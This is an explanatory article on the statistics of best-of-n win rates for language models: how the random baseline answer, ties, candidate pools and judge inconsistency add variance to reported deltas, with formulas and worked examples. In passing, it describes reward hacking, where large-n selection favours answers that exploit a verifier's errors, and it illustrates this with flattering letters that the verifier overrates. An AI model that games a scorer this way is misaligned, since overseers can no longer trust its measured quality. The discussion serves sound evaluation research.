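# How the choice of baseline sample affects win rates in best-of-n comparisons

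## What a best-of-n win rate compares

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. Researchers often report the benefit as a win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the chosen answer beats a single answer that the same model wrote without selection. That single answer is a random draw, so a different draw could turn some wins into losses and change the reported win rate even if the method stayed the same.

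Best-of-n sampling is widely used. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity and to its working with existing models as they are. It is also called "rejection sampling", among other names, as Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) note in *When Life Gives You Samples*.

### One prompt, step by step

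Take the prompt "Write a polite letter asking my landlord to repair the heating", with n = 5.

1. The model writes five letters. It picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words, so the letters differ. Together they form the candidate pool.
2. A scorer, the verifier, gives each letter a number. The letter with the highest number is the selected answer.
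3. The model writes a sixth letter in the same way as the other five. Nothing scores this one or picks it out of a group. It is the baseline answer.
4. The judge, usually another language model, reads the prompt and the two letters and declares a win, a tie or a loss for the selected answer.

The experimenter repeats this comparison for every prompt in a test set and counts the verdicts. Gupta and Srikumar (2025) used this method in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* and found that wins exceeded losses by more than 35 percentage points in some cases. Other experimenters replace the random sixth letter with the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always taking the most probable next word.

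The verifier is often a reward model, a network trained on human-ranked pairs of answers to predict an answer's quality. A simpler option is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under some language model; the candidate with the lowest perplexity wins. Best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates within one prompt, and a scorer can do well on average while getting that order wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-4.1-mini scored four answers to each of 24 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Within a single prompt, which is the comparison that matters for selection, the correlation was only 0.29. Twenty-four prompts are too few to pin down either figure, but the gap is large.

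If the verifier, rather than a separate judge, compared the two letters, the selected letter would lose only if the sixth letter outscored all five candidates. All six letters come from the same model in the same way, so each has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest, and the selected letter would win five times out of six, or 83% of the time. More generally, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that when one scorer both selects and judges, the win rate is at most n/(n+1), and it comes close to that if the model rarely repeats itself.

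This 83% would not measure quality. If the verifier and the judge both preferred whichever letter came first in alphabetical order, the selected letter would win just as often. The win rate can measure quality only if the judge is independent of the verifier. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, kept the two roles apart. GPT-5 picked the best of four attempts, while the benchmark's win rates came from human experts. An independent judge can also expose reward hacking, which Sriraman and Block discuss. When n is large enough, the search starts to find answers that score well because of the verifier's mistakes, and a judge that does not share those mistakes will mark them down.

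### Why comparisons and not accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. For a school mathematics problem the key is a number, so Khairi and colleagues scored the mathematics part of their study by exact match and the open-ended prompts by win rate. The landlord letter has no key, because many different letters would do, some better than others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of language models as judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out that it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program that marks such answers, and that older metrics based on similarity to a reference text do not work either.

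Answers can also be scored without an opponent, using a rubric that lists criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt and gives each a weight. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. The landlord letter might earn points for naming the fault, asking for a date and staying polite. An experimenter who scored the selected answers this way could do without comparing them to a baseline answer, though measuring an improvement would still require a score for ordinary answers.

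The usual objection to grading answers one at a time is that somebody has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers instead. Zheng and colleagues add that individual grades may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes.

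*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a more theoretical argument. It considers data that consist only of verdicts on pairs of answers, and sets two conditions for any measure of a model. First, for a fixed prompt and a fixed pair of answers, the measure must rise when the probability of a win rises. Second, each comparison must count in proportion to how often its prompt, answer and opposing answer occur. The paper proves that only a win rate satisfies both conditions, up to a rescaling of the win probabilities. This does not rule out rubrics, which use information from outside the pairs. The proof also shows that a win rate is always measured against a particular source of opposing answers. In the standard best-of-n experiment, that source is the model itself, answering once.

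### Win rate, delta and ties

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the selected answer wins. Many experimenters instead report the delta, which is the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points. It runs from −100 (every comparison lost) to +100 (every comparison won). When n is 1, the selected answer is another ordinary answer, so the expected delta is 0.

When there are no ties, every prompt that is not a win is a loss, so the loss rate is 100 minus the win rate, and

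$$\text{delta} = 2 \times \text{win rate} - 100.$$

When both quantities are expressed as fractions, delta = 2 × win rate − 1, so a delta of 35 points means a win rate of 67.5%. This is less impressive than "35 points" may suggest, because a verifier that ranked answers exactly as the judge does could reach 66.7% with only two candidates.

The factor of 2 applies to errors as well. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, and a new set of baseline answers turns one loss into a win. The win rate rises by 1 point, but the delta rises by 2 because there is one more win and one fewer loss. An uncertainty of 2 points in a delta is therefore equivalent to an uncertainty of 1 point in a win rate, and error figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both refer to deltas or both refer to win rates.

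The conversion fails when there are ties, which can be frequent. Language-model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called the rest ties. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and codes the results as 1, −1 and 0; the average of these codes, times 100, is the delta. In one test, Zheng and colleagues used pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, which is close to the situation in a best-of-n comparison. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three judges they tried, but it gave matching verdicts in the two orders only 65% of the time, so the other 35% would all be ties under the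 swapping rule.

Doubling the win rate and subtracting 100 can give a badly wrong delta when many comparisons are ties. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians preferred the accuracy of OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to that of GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%. The remaining 40.3% were ties. The delta, which they call the "win difference", is 45.0 − 14.7, or about +30 points. The formula would give −10, making the better system appear worse.

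One remedy, used by Beirami and colleagues and by Sriraman and Block, is to count a tie as half a win. OpenEvidence then scores 45.0 + 20.15 = 65.15%, and the formula gives +30 again. Patwardhan and colleagues instead count ties as full wins, reporting that 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work products were better than or as good as the human expert's. A reader can work out the loss rate (52.4%) from that number alone, but not the delta.

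The choice of judge also affects the size of a delta. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the physicians' comparisons, the models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but their deltas were generally more extreme.

### The expected delta and the reported one

Suppose the model has ten possible answers to the landlord prompt, all equally likely. The judge prefers the selected letter to seven of them and prefers the other three to the selected letter. The selected letter's expected win rate on this prompt is 70%, and its expected delta is 70 − 30 = +40 points.

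The experimenter wants to know this expected value. Someone who uses the model without best-of-n might receive any of the ten letters, so a fair account of what selection adds has to include all ten. But the experiment draws only one of them, and records a win if it is one of the seven or a loss if it is one of the three. The recorded win rate for this prompt is therefore either 100% or 0%, although the expected value is 70%.

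Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as a mean plus a random part that averages to zero. Here the mean is 0.7, and the random part is +0.3 when the selected letter wins and −0.7 when it loses. These average to zero because the letter wins 70% of the time. Beirami and colleagues make the same point by calling a single comparison an unbiased estimator of the win rate, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions, though any one result can be far off.

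Over a whole test set there are likewise two numbers. The expected delta averages over all the baseline answers that the model could have given to each prompt. The realised delta uses the baseline answers that the model did give, and it is the one that appears in the paper. (Formal definitions of the win rate usually average over the selected answers as well. To isolate the effect of the baseline, it helps to keep the selected answers as they are and let only the baseline answers vary.)

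A test set of three prompts is enough to show how the two can part. Say the selected answer beats 7 of 10 possible baselines on the first prompt, 5 of 10 on the second and 9 of 10 on the third. The expected win rate is 70% and the expected delta is +40. With one baseline answer per prompt, the experiment has four possible results:

| Prompts won | Reported win rate | Reported delta | Probability |
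|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | +100 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | +33.3 | 48.5% |
| 1 | 33.3% | −33.3 | 18.5% |
| 0 | 0% | −100 | 1.5% |

None of the four deltas is +40. In one experiment out of five, the delta is negative, and best-of-n seems to make the answers worse. A real test would use more than three prompts, and with hundreds of them the lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel. How completely they cancel depends on the spread, which statisticians describe with three standard terms.

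The *variance* of a number is the average squared distance between its possible values and their mean, weighted by probability. In the table, the result +100 is 60 points from the mean of +40, and −100 is 140 points from it. Squaring the distance for every result and averaging by probability gives a variance of about 2,440. Squared points are hard to picture, so people usually take the square root, called the *standard deviation*. Here it is about 49 points, a rough measure of how far a typical result is from +40.

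The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate. It measures how much a reported figure would typically vary if somebody ran the experiment again. For the three-prompt test, it is the same 49 points. Miller recommends printing it in brackets under every score, as is common in other sciences.

A standard error is meaningful only if it is clear what would change when the experiment is repeated. Miller assumes a new set of questions drawn from a much larger pool. The 49 points above assume that the model writes new baseline answers while the prompts, the selected answers and the judge's preferences stay the same. The variance that comes from new baseline answers alone is the baseline-draw variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "prediction noise", which comes from sampling new answers to the same questions, and "data noise",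 which comes from using a finite sample of questions.

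## How much variance one random baseline adds

The standard deviation of 49 points in the three-prompt example came from listing every possible result. That is impossible for a test with hundreds of prompts, but a short formula gives the same answer. It uses the selected answer's chance of winning and its chance of losing on each prompt.

### From one verdict to a whole test set

Suppose the selected letter to the landlord stays fixed while the model repeatedly writes new baseline letters. Against each new baseline, the selected letter has probability p of winning, q of losing and 1 − p − q of tying. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The average score over all prompts is the delta, written as a fraction.

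The expected score on this prompt is p − q. Squaring the score gives 1 for a win or a loss and 0 for a tie, so the expected square is p + q. A variance equals the expected square minus the square of the expected value:

$$\text{variance of one verdict} = p + q - (p - q)^2.$$

The selected letter beats seven of the ten possible baselines and loses to three, so p = 0.7, q = 0.3 and the variance is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Without ties, the formula reduces to 4p(1 − p). This is four times the variance of a 0-or-1 score, p(1 − p), because changing a win to a loss moves the delta twice as far as it moves the win rate.

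For a test set of m prompts, the delta is the sum of m such scores divided by m. The model writes every baseline answer separately, so a lucky draw on one prompt has no bearing on the next, and the variances add up. Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{delta}) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\,p_i + q_i - (p_i - q_i)^2\,\right].$$

In the three-prompt example, the win chances were 70%, 50% and 90%, so the variances are 0.84, 1 and 0.36. These sum to 2.20. Dividing by 9 gives 0.244, or about 2,440 squared percentage points, the same figure as before.

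*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* derives an expression of the same form for accuracy tests and states that it requires the randomness to act on each question separately. Sampling new answers meets this condition. Retraining the model from a different random seed does not, because a new training run can shift the answers to many questions together. The condition still holds when the prompts include translations of the same request. Hindi and Arabic versions of a request are far from independent as a sample of what users ask, but the model still draws a separate baseline answer for each.

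### Close contests, one-sided prompts and ties

Without ties, the variance of one verdict is largest, at 1, when p and q are both one half. It falls slowly at first as the contest becomes less even, to 0.96 at a win chance of 60% and 0.84 at 70%, and then faster, to 0.64 at 80% and 0.36 at 90%. The variance is zero if the selected letter would beat every letter the model could write, or lose to every one, because a new baseline letter would not change the verdict.

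Redrawing the baselines therefore changes the delta most when every prompt in the test set is an even contest. The standard deviation from the baseline draw is then $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ prompts, which is 10 points for 100, 4.5 for 500 and 3.2 for 1,000. This is the maximum for any model, verifier, judge or n.

Ties lower the variance, because the variance of one verdict is never more than p + q, the chance that the judge declares a winner. The average variance over the test set therefore cannot exceed the share of verdicts that aren't ties. When GPT-4 compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers in both orders, 35% of the comparisons would have counted as ties. At that rate, the average variance is at most 0.65, and the standard deviation is at most 81% of its maximum without ties.

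The method of asking the judge for a verdict can change the number of ties far more than that. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested two methods on 7,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% when it saw both answers and chose the better one or a tie. These tie rates would cap the average variance at 0.40 and 0.96, respectively.

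The lower cap is not an advantage, because most of the extra ties hid real differences. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal even though the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of those pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. If ties replaced 60% of the verdicts at random, the delta would shrink to 40% of its former size, but the standard deviation of a modest delta would shrink only to about 63%, the square root of 0.4. The result would vary less when the baselines were redrawn, but it would be harder to distinguish from zero.

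### Splitting the variance in two

An experimenter who draws one baseline answer per prompt sees only one verdict per prompt, which isn't enough to work out the formula's p and q. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, solves part of this problem.

Pick a prompt at random from the test set, together with its selected answer, and then draw a baseline. The verdict can vary for two reasons. The baseline may turn out strong or weak, and the selected answer may be one that beats most of the model's ordinary answers or one that beats only a few. The law states that the two contributions add up exactly:

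$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } \left[\,p+q-(p-q)^2\,\right]}_{\text{baseline draw}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } (p-q)}_{\text{differences between prompts}}.$$

In the three-prompt example, the expected scores are +0.4, 0 and +0.8, and their variance is 0.107. The average baseline-draw variance is 2.20 / 3 = 0.733. The total variance is therefore 0.84, and 87% of it comes from the baseline draw. Miller uses the same law to separate the variance from choosing questions from the variance of the scores on the chosen questions.

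The total, unlike its two parts, depends only on the overall win rate W and loss rate L:

$$\text{total variance} = W + L - (W - L)^2.$$

For the three prompts W is 0.7 and L is 0.3, which gives 0.84 again. Since the differences between prompts cannot contribute less than zero, the baseline draw cannot contribute more than the total. This puts a ceiling on the baseline-draw standard deviation of any published delta:

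$$\text{standard deviation} \le \sqrt{\frac{W + L - (W - L)^2}{m}}.$$

The win rate, the loss rate and the number of prompts are enough to calculate an upper limit on the variance that one random baseline adds. The actual variance equals this limit when every prompt has the same expected score, and is lower when some prompts are near-certain wins and others near-certain losses.

Miller warns that the short formula for right-or-wrong scores tends to overstate the error when scores can take values in between, as they do when a tie counts as half a win. In the physicians' comparison of OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% and lost 14.7%, so the total variance of a verdict is 0.597 − 0.092 = 0.505. Counting ties as half-wins gives a win rate of 65.15%, and putting that into 4p(1 − p) gives 0.908, which makes the standard error about a third too large.

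A real test lies below the ceiling by an amount that depends on how the prompts differ, which can't be measured with only one verdict per prompt. Results on accuracy tests allow a guess. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, and sampling the answers accounts for two thirds of the total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that a beta distribution with more questions near the extremes than in the middle fits data from real tests well. A short calculation shows that sampling then accounts for half the variance. That paper's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is uncertain whether either fraction applies to win rates.

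The split also depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that sampling noise was larger than the differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Gupta and Srikumar sampled at 0.8, so which baseline sample they drew probably mattered a good deal.

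### The ideal case

The split depends only on n in one case, when the judge always agrees with the verifier and neither ever ranks two answers equal.

Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that a given answer beats. For an answer drawn at random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (an answer has a 10% chance of being in the top 10%, and so on). The selected answer has the highest u of the n candidates. The probability that all n values lie below some level τ is τⁿ, so the selected answer's u averages n/(n+1) and its u² averages n/(n+2).

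A selected answer with a given u wins against a random baseline with probability u, so the variance of a recorded win is u(1 − u). Averaging this over the possible values of u gives the baseline-draw variance per prompt:

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+2} = \frac{n}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

A win-or-loss result with win rate n/(n+1) has a total variance of n/(n+1)², and the baseline draw contributes (n+1)/(n+2) of that total. At n = 1 the baseline draw contributes 1/6, or two thirds of the total, as in Miller's example with evenly spread questions.

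These are variances of the win rate. The delta's variance is four times as large, so the delta's standard deviation over $m$ prompts is $2\sqrt{n/((n+1)(n+2)\,m)}$. For a test set of 500 prompts, the formulas give the following values.

| n | Expected win rate | Expected delta | Standard deviation of the delta | Baseline draw's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 3.7 points | 67% |
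| 2 | 66.7% | +33.3 | 3.7 points | 75% |
| 5 | 83.3% | +66.7 | 3.1 points | 86% |
| 10 | 90.9% | +81.8 | 2.5 points | 92% |
| 25 | 96.2% | +92.3 | 1.7 points | 96% |
| 100 | 99.0% | +98.0 | 0.9 points | 99% |

The noise shrinks as n grows, but the share of it that comes from the baseline draw rises towards 100%. With 100 candidates, nearly every selected answer is close to the best the model can write, so its chance of winning hardly differs between prompts. It loses only when the baseline happens to be exceptionally good. This happens about five times in 500 prompts, give or take two, and each loss lowers delta by 0.4 points.

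### When the model repeats itself

If a model sometimes writes the same answer twice, its best-of-n win rate falls below n/(n+1), the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues prove. Their proof assumes a finite number of possible answers, no two of which get the same score.

The shortfall from that limit is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two independent answers to the prompt are identical. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the shortfall is at most (n − 1)δ/2. With n = 100 and δ = 1 in 10,000, it is at most half a percentage point. The landlord letter easily meets this condition, because even two very similar letters will differ in some word. Beirami and colleagues give "What is the capital of France?" as an example of a prompt whose answers vary little, and it does not meet the condition.

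When one answer is likely, the win rate stays below 100% however large n becomes. In the simplest example, the model has two equally probable answers, one better than the other. A large pool almost always contains the better answer, so best-of-n selects it. Half the time the baseline is that same answer, which is a tie, and half the time it is the worse one, which is a win for best-of-n. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate levels off at 75%.

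The baseline-draw variance levels off too as n grows, whereas in the ideal case it would keep falling towards zero. In this example p is 0.5 and q is 0, so the verdict has a variance of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the delta over 500 such prompts has a standard deviation of 2.2 points at any large n. If a model gives only one answer to a prompt, every comparison is a tie, and the prompt adds neither noise nor information about selection.

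### Why real experiments are noisier at large n

The ideal win rate at n = 100 is 99%, but Gupta and Srikumar's results were far lower. With their best verifier, a reward model based on Gemma, the delta at n = 100 on their two multilingual benchmarks was above 20 points for all six models they tested and above 35 for two of them. Without ties, deltas of 20 and 35 points correspond to win rates of 60% and 67.5%. For most models, the gains began to level off at around n = 25. One pairing of verifier and model gained very little, and selection by perplexity sometimes made answers to mathematics and programming prompts worse.

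At win rates like these, the standard deviation for 500 prompts can be at most 4.4 points (for a delta of 20) or 4.2 points (for a delta of 35). The ideal formula gives 0.9 points at n = 100. An experimenter who relies on that formula and expects the noise to fade as n grows could underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of more than four.

The cause is disagreement between verifier and judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured how much of the possible improvement is lost with a typical verifier. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Selecting by these scores gave 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over random choice. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The four answers came from more than one model,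 so this was not quite the standard best-of-n set-up. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) used one reward model as the judge and others as verifiers, and found that best-of-n did better when the verifier's rankings were more highly correlated with the judge's.

Sriraman and Block explain why the disagreement can do more harm when the pool is larger. They define a verifier's error as the share of pairs of ordinary answers on which it contradicts the true preference. A pair counts as half if it is a tie under only one of the two. An answer is at most n times as likely to be selected by best-of-n as to come from a single draw, so the verifier's mistakes can count up to n times as heavily among selected answers. The true win rate can then fall below the win rate computed from the verifier's scores by as much as n times the error.

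Suppose, for example, that one letter in a hundred opens with an effusive compliment to the landlord. The verifier scores these letters above all others, the judge ranks them below all others, and the two agree about everything else. They disagree on only about 2% of ordinary pairs, so the verifier looks excellent. But it selects a flattering letter whenever the pool contains one. With five candidates, this happens 5% of the time and lowers the win rate from 83% to 79%. With a hundred candidates, it happens 63% of the time and lowers the win rate from 99% to 37%.

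The delta in this example would be very stable because on each prompt the selected letter beats either almost every baseline or almost none. Redrawing the baselines for 500 prompts would move the delta by only about 0.7 points, compared with a ceiling of 4.3. When the win rate is near 50%, the variance from the baseline draw can be large, but it isn't always.

A verifier that is imprecise about most answers, rather than one that badly misjudges a few, tends to select answers in the middle of the model's quality range, where the random choice of baseline matters most. If it ranked answers purely by chance, the selected answer would be an ordinary one at any n, and the figure in the first row of the table, 3.7 points for 500 prompts, would apply. GPT-5's low success rate at picking the best of four answers suggests that real verifiers are closer to the imprecise kind.

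For such a verifier, one can roughly estimate the noise by treating the selected answers as if they came from a much smaller pool under ideal conditions. The ideal formula, which accepts fractional n, gives a win rate of 60% at n = 1.5 and 67.5% at about n = 2.1. For 500 prompts, the corresponding standard deviations are 3.7 and 3.6 points. On this estimate, going from 5 candidates to 100 would hardly reduce the noise.

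### A delta of 15 points with 250 and with 2,100 prompts

Suppose a study reports a delta of 15 points with no ties, or a win rate of 57.5%. The total variance of one verdict is then 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775. The table gives the baseline-draw standard deviation for one language with 250 prompts and for about 2,100 prompts, roughly the total for eight or nine such languages. All the figures are calculated from the formulas above, not measured in an experiment.

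| Assumption about the prompts | 250 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: same win chance on every prompt | 6.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Small-pool estimate: baseline draw contributes 70% of the variance | 5.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Beta pattern from accuracy tests: baseline draw contributes 50% | 4.4 points | 1.5 points |

With this many prompts, the delta closely follows a bell curve, so about 95% of redrawn results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected value. If the standard deviation is at its ceiling, that is 12 points either way for 250 prompts and 4 points either way for 2,100. A reported delta of 15 in one language would then be compatible with an expected delta anywhere from 3 to 27, before allowing for the choice of prompts or an inconsistent judge. Over all the languages, the same delta would be compatible with an expected value between about 11 and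 19. Even with the lowest estimate of the standard deviation for 250 prompts, 4.4 points, the margin is nearly 9 points either way.

Multilingual studies often publish both averaged and per-language results. Gupta and Srikumar average their main deltas over all the languages in a benchmark, nine in one case and seven in the other, and also report each language separately. When they changed the baseline in a pilot, they saw roughly 2 points of variation, about what one would expect from a couple of thousand prompts. A delta for Hindi or Arabic alone uses only a fraction of the prompts, so its standard deviation is about three times as large.

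Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many prompts. An experimenter who draws one baseline answer per prompt would need almost 9,800 prompts to bring the ceiling for a delta of 15 down to 1 point.

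## Other sources of noise in the same win rate

Two teams could test best-of-n on the same model, with the same n, verifier and judge, and still report different win rates. Their baseline answers would differ, their prompts and candidate pools might differ too, and the judge might give different verdicts on identical pairs of answers. To measure the noise from one of these sources, an experimenter has to resample that source and hold the others fixed.

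| Source | What to redraw | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline draw | The baseline answer to each prompt | Prompts, selected answers, and the judge's verdict on any given pair |
| Candidate pool | The n candidates for each prompt, followed by a new selection | Prompts, baseline answers, and the judge's verdict on any given pair |
| Judge noise | The verdict on each pair | Prompts, both answers, their order, and the judge's instructions |
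| Prompt sample | The test set | The expected score on each prompt, approximated by averaging many pools, baselines and verdicts |

### Prompts and candidate pools

Nobody can redraw the prompts alone, because every new prompt needs its own candidates, baseline answer and verdict. The usual substitute is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples prompts from the existing test set with replacement and recalculates the delta each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that, with one stored verdict per prompt, the standard deviation of these deltas equals the ceiling from the last section, so it reflects the total variance. An ordinary error bar over prompts therefore already covers the baseline draw, the candidate pool and judge noise, and adding a separate allowance for the baseline would count its noise twice.

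Measuring how much noise comes from the prompts themselves takes several verdicts per prompt. Each prompt's average verdict still contains some luck. With K verdicts per prompt, the variance of these averages is the prompt variance plus 1/K of the variance within prompts, so the experimenter has to subtract the second part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding problems doesn't help, because the error goes in the same direction on every one.

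Redrawing the candidate pool is expensive, since each repetition needs n new answers per prompt. A cheaper method is to store one larger pool and form smaller pools from it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, average over every possible subset of size n. There is no need to list the subsets. If the verifier ranks M stored answers without ties, the answer at rank j is the selected answer in a share

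$$\binom{M-j}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

of them, a formula that *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses for image generators. With ten stored letters to the landlord and n = 5, the top-ranked letter is the selected answer in 50% of the 252 possible pools, the second in 28% and the third in 14%. Judging the stored letters against one baseline and weighting the verdicts by these shares gives the average result over all 252 pools. It still depends on which ten letters the model happened to write.

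Random noise in the verifier's scores causes a different problem if the experimenter also uses those scores to evaluate the selected answer. A letter can be selected because it got a lucky score, and the same score then makes best-of-n look better than it is. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) avoids this by scoring each candidate several times, selecting with all the scores but one, and evaluating with the remaining one. Having an independent judge evaluate the selected answer also avoids the problem.

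The pool and the baseline also interact. In the ideal case from the last section, where the judge agrees with the verifier, take a baseline that beats a share u of the model's ordinary answers. A fresh pool loses to it with probability uⁿ. Averaging uⁿ(1 − uⁿ) over u gives the variance of a recorded win when only the pool changes:

$$\frac{n}{(n+1)(2n+1)}.$$

For n = 5, redrawing only the pool produces 55% of the total variance, and redrawing only the baseline produces 86%. At n = 100 the shares are 50% and 99%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a win depends on both draws together. Almost any pool beats a weak baseline, so a new pool matters only when the baseline is strong. This means you can't get the total variance by redrawing one source at a time and adding the results.

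### Judging the same pair twice

Suppose an experimenter draws twenty new baseline letters for the landlord prompt and has the judge compare each with the selected letter once. The verdicts may differ because the baseline changed or because the judge was run again, so their spread can't be attributed to baseline-draw variance alone.

In another example with ten equally likely baseline letters, the judge always prefers the selected letter to six of them, always prefers two of them to the selected letter, and is equally likely to choose either letter in the other two comparisons. The selected letter's chance of winning is 70%, so the variance of one verdict is 0.84, the same as for a perfectly repeatable judge with the same win rate. But the expected scores are +1 against six letters, −1 against two and 0 against two, and their variance is 0.64. This is the baseline-draw variance, and the other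 0.20 is judge noise.

A second verdict on each pair separates the two. The answers are the same, so any disagreement comes from the judge. If v₁ and v₂ are the two verdicts, coded as +1, 0 or −1, then

$$\text{judge noise} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average of } (v_1 - v_2)^2.$$

Without ties, every disagreement contributes 4 to the average, so the variance from judge noise is twice the disagreement rate. In the example, the two verdicts disagree half the time on two of the ten letters, so the disagreement rate is 10% and the variance from judge noise is 0.20. Subtracting this from 0.84 leaves 0.64 for the baseline draw.

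The second run must use the same answer order and instruction wording, and it must generate a new reply rather than return one from the provider's cache. The ceiling from the last section still holds because it limits the combined noise from the baseline draw and the judge. The estimates below the ceiling, which put the baseline draw at 50% or 70% of the total, assumed a judge that always repeats its verdict.

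### How often a repeated verdict differs

Many experimenters set the judge's temperature to zero and assume that it will then repeat itself. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this assumption with four judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the principal judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Claude Sonnet. Ten models answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks that compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Ayyagari stored the answers and ran the judges on them ten times. (One Sonnet version did not finish AlpacaEval 2.)

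When Gemini judged the same pair twice, its verdicts differed 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, 87.5% of the pairs got the same verdict in all ten runs, while on the other 12.5% two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Among the other judges, Haiku's disagreement rate was 0.13% on Arena-Hard, and the older Sonnet's was 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so the true rates may be higher, and part of Haiku's consistency could come from the cache.

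A 5% disagreement rate means a judge-noise variance of at most 0.10, about a tenth of the total for a modest delta. Judge noise has an even smaller effect on the standard deviation. With 500 prompts and a baseline-draw variance of 0.60, redrawing the baselines gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and adding judge-noise variance of 0.10 raises it to 3.7.

Judge noise could be much larger when the answers are closer in quality and the temperature is higher. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers of similar quality 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair. This "flip rate" is not the same measure as Ayyagari's. If 14% of the verdicts on a pair go against the majority, two runs on that pair disagree about 24% of the time. Averaged over all the pairs,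 Yagubyan's figure corresponds to a disagreement rate of roughly 14% to 24%, provided that ties are rare. Judge noise would then make up between a quarter and a half of the total variance.

Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between trials, so position effects may account for some of these flips. At temperature 0, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The selected and baseline answers come from the same model and often resemble each other more than answers from two different models would, so a best-of-n comparison may have more judge noise than Ayyagari measured with the same judge.

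### Answer noise and question noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* studies tests that have an answer key, so it does not cover noise from a judge. It compares models in pairs by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question. It then splits the variation in this difference into prediction noise (from new answers) and data noise (from the choice of questions). Prediction noise was usually larger. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect of difficulty, but it does not cancel the randomness in individual answers.

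On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance. The gap was wider for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The data standard error was about one sixth of the prediction standard error, so the choice of tasks contributed under 3% of the variance.

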